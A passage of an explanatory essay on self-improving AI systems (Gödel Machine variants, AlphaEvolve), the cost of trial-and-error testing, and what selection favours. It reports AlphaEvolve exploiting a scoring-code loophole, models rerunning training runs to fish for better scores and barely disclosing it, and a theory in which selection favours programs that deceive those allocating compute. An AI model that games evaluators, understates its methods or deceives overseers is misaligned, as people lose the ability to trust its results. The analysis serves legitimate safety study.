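The experiment gives less reason to expect them to continue. When the program could keep editing itself for 200 attempts, it reached 64 percent accuracy starting from the evolved version and 61 percent starting from scratch, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the program a head start, but it may not have raised the level it could eventually reach.

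Among other things, the program had learned to use the results of trials. It wrote code to track scores across versions and kept notes on why changes had worked or failed. In one note, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63 percent, but too harsh, while version 64 was more balanced and slightly less accurate. It proposed combining the two. A later version accepted 94 percent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. In the next note, the program attributed this to an over-correction and listed explicit reasons to reject a paper.

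These notes are good evidence of directed variation, and the mistake shows why the program still needed tests. Its diagnosis was sensible, but it couldn't predict how far a change of wording would shift the decisions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the program improved little or not at all on paper reviewing when they removed the archive or prevented the program from editing its change-making code. The middle claim describes this program best, as it does the older system.

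The main experiments kept the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents outside the program's control. In an early test, Zhang and colleagues let the program change the rule for choosing parents, and the Cambridge work on the Red Queen Gödel Machine let evaluators change too. But people still chose to keep an archive of competing variants.

### Better evidence for each change

All these systems can store records of hundreds of attempts, but the Darwin and Huxley versions base each edit on a single failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the editor two records to compare. Some edits used the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which could reveal a weakness that affected both. Others used two agents' attempts at the same task. If one had succeeded, the other could look for what the successful agent had done differently and adapt the idea to its own code.

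Liu and colleagues compared this system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same language model and starting agent. Each system made 24 edits and 200 task attempts, and the different kinds of edit used similar amounts of text. On the SWE-bench subset, the Mendel version scored 78.3 percent and the Huxley version 73.3 percent. On the Polyglot subset, they scored 93.2 and 77.9 percent, respectively.

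The difference is only three tasks on SWE-bench but about nine on Polyglot. Removing the comparisons between tasks lowered the Polyglot score to 79.7 percent, and removing the comparisons between agents lowered it to 74.6 percent. The second score is about two tasks below the Huxley version's, even though that system had neither kind of comparison. Differences of two or three tasks are therefore hard to interpret, especially since Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs.

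The agents evolved on Polyglot also attempted tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The original agent solved 16.7 percent, the Huxley version 13.3 percent and the Mendel version 26.7 percent. Better evidence seems to have led to changes that also helped on tasks outside the search.

It would be a mistake to add up the gains from one system to the next:

| Comparison | Benchmark | Start | Older system | Newer system |
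|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley against Darwin | SWE-bench subset | 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Huxley against Darwin | Polyglot subset | 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Hyperagents against Darwin | Full Polyglot | 8.4% (Darwin 14.2%) | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Mendel against Huxley | SWE-bench subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel against Huxley | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine finished at 30.5 percent on Polyglot in one study and 77.9 percent in another. The difference came mostly from the second study's much better language model, which solved 50.8 percent of the tasks before any self-modification. None of these systems improved its language model, which was the source of most of its ability.

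The Mendel version is also consistent with the middle claim, but it makes the strong claim less plausible. It had more information about what to change but no extra trials, and that information would have made no difference if the edits had been blind.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms instead of better versions of itself. A person supplies a starting program and code that scores the results. Language models read earlier programs with their scores and suggest edits. The system then runs the edited programs and stores the good ones for later rounds.

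AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for this method, and that program had to run before anyone knew whether it would find anything. But anyone can check the resulting formula by multiplying out the algebra, without trying it on any matrices. The search fits the middle claim, while the algorithm it found is another improvement that a proof can establish.

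AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which reduced total training time by about 1 percent. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, so this was a small step towards recursive self-improvement in the structural sense. As with the sorting routines, the engineers had to time the code.

A version that always gave the language model the original program, instead of successful later ones, did worse on both types of problem the developers tested. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's proposals led to better results when they could build on successful programs from earlier rounds.

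Later in 2025, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It was also good at finding loopholes in the scoring code. For one geometry problem, the code allowed a tiny error when checking whether distances were equal, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. Exact arithmetic can close a loophole like this once someone notices it.

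### Comparing directed and random changes

A fair test of the strong claim would give a language model and a random editor the same starting program, evaluator and number of trials. None of the comparisons above includes random edits. The closest is the test of the Mendel version, which compares well-informed edits with less informed ones.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why better information should help. An agent has many features, each either right or faulty, and it passes a task only if every feature the task depends on is right. Suppose there are 100 features, 10 are faulty and each task depends on four. An editor that picks a feature at random has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a fault. Given a task that the agent failed, the editor can pick from that task's four features, which raises the chance to at least 1 in 4. If the same fault caused two failures and the two tasks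 share only one feature, that feature is the one to fix.

In simulations, the Mendel version did better as its comparisons became more informative, and did no better than the Huxley version when the comparisons provided no extra information. This result is partly built into the model, so it doesn't measure how informative the comparisons are in real programs.

A comparison with random changes should measure how often a change improves the score and by how much. The share of modified agents that can still edit code is a poor substitute. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's modified agents could, but so could an agent whose only change was a misspelled comment. Random typing would be a weak control because it would almost never add a working new feature, since there are more than 10³⁹ possible lines of 20 characters. Copying, deleting and swapping existing lines would be a stronger control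 because it is more likely to produce a program that runs.

I expect the language model would win easily, but it would be useful to know by how much. If informed edits needed a thousand times fewer trials, it would be misleading to call both methods "evolution" without mentioning the difference.

### Why these systems use selection

Zhang and colleagues relied on tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system would help. For example, a new testing tool might seem obviously useful but confuse a model that had learned to work in a different way. This is a good reason to run the changed agent, because people can predict so little about a language model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that better prediction is impossible.

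We also shouldn't treat each system as independent evidence that selection is necessary. Hyperagents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley version reuses the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, and the Mendel version builds on the Huxley version. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs optimisation algorithms and borrows the Darwin Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents. It records programs that crash but never uses them as parents. One successful design has spread, and nobody built these systems to test whether a different approach would work.

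The results also depend on the language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to make its edits. Current models are much better programmers and might produce far fewer broken children. If a stronger model made steady progress without an archive, that would show that the version without an archive did poorly because of the older model's limits. If the stronger model still made little progress, the case for the middle claim would be stronger.

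A more direct test would be to have the model predict each child's score before the system runs it. If the model ranked 50 proposed changes and its first choice was nearly always the best, the system could skip most of the trials, and eventually there might be good grounds to accept a change without running it. If the ranking were no better than chance, the system would have to run all 50, however convincing the reasons for each change sounded.

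## How the need for trials affects the pace and direction of progress

The dispute over trial and error matters for forecasts because trials take time and computing power. Suppose a self-improving system takes a week to test a proposed change, can run ten tests at once, and has one proposal in 50 work on average. The chance of at least one success in a week is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so the system waits about five and a half weeks on average for an improvement. If one proposal in five works, the weekly chance is 89 percent and the average wait is about eight days.

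| Proposals that work | Tests at once | Average wait for an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10 | 5.5 weeks |
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 1.2 weeks |
| 1 in 5 | 10 | 1.1 weeks |
| 1 in 5 | 100 | 1.0 weeks |
| All | 1 | 1.0 weeks |

Ten times better foresight makes this system only about five times faster, because some weeks now produce several successes and the table includes only the first. If the system can combine them all, it gets the full factor of ten. More computing power can also make up for poor foresight, as the second row shows. But neither better foresight nor more computing power can reduce the wait below a week if the system has to test each change before building on it. To go faster, it needs a shorter test or predictions reliable enough to let it skip some tests, and it can't skip any if the middle claim is true.

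### Computing power for experiments

Faster researchers don't help much if they have to queue for computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Counting AI systems as labour, ten times as much labour with the same computing power gives about 3.5 times the progress. According to Tadepalli, the independent evaluator METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli's own figure is less than half, because he also counts the extra computing power that a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence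 METR had found most informative.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, since researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms are better.

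Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Kaplan notes that researchers can forecast a model's strength from its loss, a measure of how well it compresses text. A reliable forecast reduces the need for full-scale tests, but somebody has to check that it still holds for new kinds of model.

### How well current models choose what to try

The success rates in the example are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real ones. Some recent experiments roughly indicate how well AI systems can predict which research ideas will work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that language models often propose ideas that look plausible but don't work, so they built a system to test the ideas and learn from the results.

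In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, worth thousands of dollars, to beat a strong existing method. The models had no internet access and had never seen the human method.

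By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If someone tries a useless method ten times and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

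Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. A low score on this test can therefore reflect poor execution as well as poor foresight. The test also covers only one invention.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less precisely defined task. They gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for GPUs. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference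 and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both sets of authors found them similar to their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering without help. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours refining a paper that reported failure. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

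Inaccurate tests can slow progress even when a system is good at predicting which changes will work. Suppose one proposal in five would work, but the system's tests wrongly reject four out of five of those. Only one proposal in 25 then gets through, and the average wait in the earlier example rises from about eight days to three weeks.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in frontier AI research the company had deliberately limited.

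Models do much better when they can measure progress. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models in August 2026. The task was to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

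Most of the models had similar ideas, and the best ones stood out by experimenting more carefully. They repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. In one run, Kimi K3 used a simulation to find settings that looked much better in theory but made real training slightly worse. The middle claim describes cases like this, where a well-informed prediction still needs a test.

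These results may not hold for long. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Still, in November 2026 none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

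If models become excellent at measurable tasks and remain poor at open-ended ones, the slow parts will increasingly determine the overall speed. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point using Amdahl's law in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. For example, if a project takes three days of programming and seven of testing, programming a hundred times faster shortens it from ten days to just over seven.

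### Generation time

Some forecasts go further and predict growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability passes every finite level before a particular date. A common model is

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

where A is the system's capability and k and r are constants. If r is greater than 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote. Forecasters don't generally expect capability to become infinite, but they may expect the curve to describe a long period of growth before something stops it.

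*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that this equation treats improvement as continuous. But a system has to find an improvement, build a successor and put it to work before the successor can contribute to the next improvement. The time one cycle takes is called the *generation time*.

If the generation time can never fall below a week, there are at most 52 generations in a year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total after a year may be enormous but must be finite, however quickly the gains grow. For capability to reach a vertical asymptote, infinitely many generations have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

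The time each generation takes also has to shrink fast enough. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total time grows without limit and capability has no asymptote. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Capability then has an asymptote even if each generation adds the same amount, because the gains still add up without limit. The paper proves that an asymptote requires both a finite total time and unlimited total gains, and that the two together are sufficient.

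A shrinking doubling time is not enough to produce a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite at a finite date. If capability doubles in the first week, quadruples in the second and grows sixteenfold in the third, the doubling time falls from seven days to three and a half and then to less than two. But each generation still takes a week, so capability is still finite after any number of weeks.

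In the earlier example, better foresight reduces the average generation time from five and a half weeks towards a minimum of one week. If the middle claim is right and useful tests have some minimum length, growth towards an asymptote must eventually stop. The limit would remain even if the middle claim were wrong, because training a successor or making a new chip also takes time. According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some cycles, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take only seconds, but a system that improves nothing else will probably soon run out of gains.

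Progress without an asymptote can still be extremely fast. A system that improved by 10 percent a week would be about 140 times more capable after a year, on the same measure. The paper forecasts that growth might accelerate while AI takes over the research, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off as the remaining improvements run out. It suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than knowing only how quickly their models' scores are rising.

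### What selection favours

The need for trials also affects what kind of successors a system produces. Selection keeps whatever scores well, and the score may reward things the designers don't want. Searching through more candidates makes this worse. Suppose each candidate's score is its real quality plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. On average, error will raise the top score out of five by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the top score out of 50 by about 1.6. The top scorer's real quality will be higher by the same amounts, so half of its apparent advantage will come from error.

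Testing the winner again removes the error if it is just noise, but if it comes from a lasting trait, such as skill at persuading the evaluator, the winner may pass that trait on to its successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what happens over many generations. In the model, AI programs design their own descendants, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Harris calls this allocation the program's fitness.

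Let yₘ(t) be the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ its fitness, and Qₙₘ the probability that it designs program n. Then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but in this model a program can design something completely different from itself, and its descendants never return to an earlier design. The model allows variation to be strongly directed, so selection still matters even if self-improving AI doesn't have to advance by trial and error.

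A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness more than its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 1,024. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents by their descendants for a similar reason.

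Fitness doesn't have to rise over time, because programs may design worse and worse descendants. Harris proves that it will approach the highest reachable level under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve good designs when later ones turn out worse. Over time, the fittest locked lines grow faster than everything else and take over.

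Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the people who allocate the computing power. Under the same assumptions, both parts approach their maximum. Even if deception makes one locked line only 10 percent fitter than another, and the fitter line starts with 1 percent of the computing power, it will have more than half after 50 generations and over 99 percent after 100.

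This result also assumes that programs can get close to maximum usefulness and maximum deception at the same time. If there is a trade-off, the outcome depends on how much each adds to a program's total score. Suppose an honest program scores 10 for usefulness, while a deceptive one scores 7 for usefulness and 4 for deception. Selection favours the deceptive program, 11 to 10, although it is less useful. If it scored only 2 for deception, selection would favour the honest program.

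Harris recommends allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, because programs gain nothing by deceiving people who don't judge them. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria, as the robot-control agent did when it could read its evaluator's code. Even high average fitness may not be safe enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out communication between programs, combining code from different lineages, and programs that change their behaviour in response to people, all of which could matter a great deal.

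### Natural selection or breeding

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will make AI systems selfish. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that gain power and protect their own survival, much as natural selection has favoured such behaviour in animals.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is more like breeding. People choose which systems to copy and can favour obedience, as dog breeders favoured tameness. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less like Darwin's natural selection as intelligent planning directs more of it. But they agree that AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

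Harris's model is closer to breeding, since people control fitness, but it can still produce deception. Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. Rice farmers, for example, pulled up the weeds they recognised and so unintentionally selected for barnyard grass that looks very much like young rice.

The comparison with breeding is therefore reassuring only if people can tell good successors from ones that merely look good. That gets harder if the successors become more capable than the people judging them. It also gets harder if companies that check carefully lose business to companies that don't, because competition then determines which systems spread, even though people make every individual choice.
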